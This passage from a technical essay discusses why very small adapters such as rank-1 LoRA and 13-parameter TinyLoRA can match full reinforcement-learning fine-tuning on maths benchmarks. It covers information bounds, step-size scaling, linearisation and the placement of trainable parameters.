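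*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with training all the weights. With a policy-gradient method on maths problems, rank-1 LoRA matched full training of Llama-3.1-8B while adjusting about 3 million parameters. They had expected this because policy-gradient training provides little information per response. A REINFORCE update is the score vector times the advantage, and given the training history, only the advantage depends on the unknown reward function. One response with a right-or-wrong reward therefore provides at most about 1 bit. Their run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, which provides at most about 320,000 bits, far less than 3 million parameters can store.

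Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces W with

W + UΣ(Σ_i v_i P_i)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the largest components of W, and the P_i are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v_i, which several weight matrices can share. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91% with 13 of these numbers and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with 13 and 84% with 120.

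The information argument does not explain why 13 parameters are enough. At 16 bits each, they hold 208 bits, while by the same count training could supply up to 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, four responses per problem and three passes). The model must have needed only a tiny part of that information. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge to solve the problems was already in the model, and that training mainly had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

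Several of their results support this explanation, though all the tests were in maths. On six benchmarks of varying difficulty, training 13 parameters achieved about 66% of the average gain from full training for the 7-billion-parameter model, while training 16 achieved about 29% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. The size of the gain also depends on how one measures the untrained model. In the benchmark comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 88.2% on GSM8K and reached 91.8% with 13 trained parameters.

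The number of parameters also affects the step size. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which tunes such adapters by Bayesian optimisation, notes that Adam moves every parameter by about the learning rate, so the change in each adapted matrix grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Going from 13 to 1,300 parameters at the same learning rate makes each step about ten times as large. To account for this, Morris and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size.

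### Few trained parameters do not make a small linear policy

TinyLoRA trains only 13 parameters of a language model that has 7.6 billion, and nearly all of the model's behaviour comes from the parameters that stay frozen. With the 13 set to zero, the model already solves most of the GSM8K problems, whereas Santana's CartPole policy acts at random when its eight weights are zero.

The model also depends non-linearly on the trained parameters. Changing one early weight matrix alters the features that every later layer receives, including h, the input to the final softmax. With 196 adapted matrices and 13 parameters, each parameter controls at least 15 matrices on average, so their changes interact. Having few trained parameters is therefore not enough for convexity results for linear models to apply.

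The closest linear model to a language model is the linearised network, which here has 13 features for each combination of text and next token. It may be accurate if training changes the parameters only slightly. But its features depend on billions of pretrained weights, unlike those of a tile-coded policy.

Thinking Machines used a similar linearisation to explain why LoRA behaves like full training. The inner products between gradients determine how an update on one token affects another, and they are approximately the same in LoRA and full training if LoRA adapts the layers with most of the parameters. This explanation cannot apply to TinyLoRA, because its gradients have 13 entries and span at most 13 dimensions. Their inner products therefore cannot reproduce the full pattern of influence between tokens.

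The placement of trainable parameters can matter more than their number. In a supervised comparison, LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse than LoRA on the other main layers, although both versions had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters. Attention-only LoRA also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH.

The overfitting argument is partly right. A 208-bit adapter cannot memorise the answers to 7,500 problems, so it can fit little of the noise in its training rewards. But it can use anything the frozen weights have already memorised, and a high score may reflect test problems that resemble the pretraining data.

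Training only a few parameters makes some measurements easier. Razin, Wang and colleagues call the natural policy gradient impractical for large language models because the Fisher matrix is so large, but with 13 parameters the matrix has only 169 entries. These would still have to be estimated from sampled responses. An experimenter could then compare ordinary and natural gradients on a real language model, and could also compare baselines with equal gradient variance. Running the same updates on the linearised model would show how much of the result a linear softmax policy accounts for.
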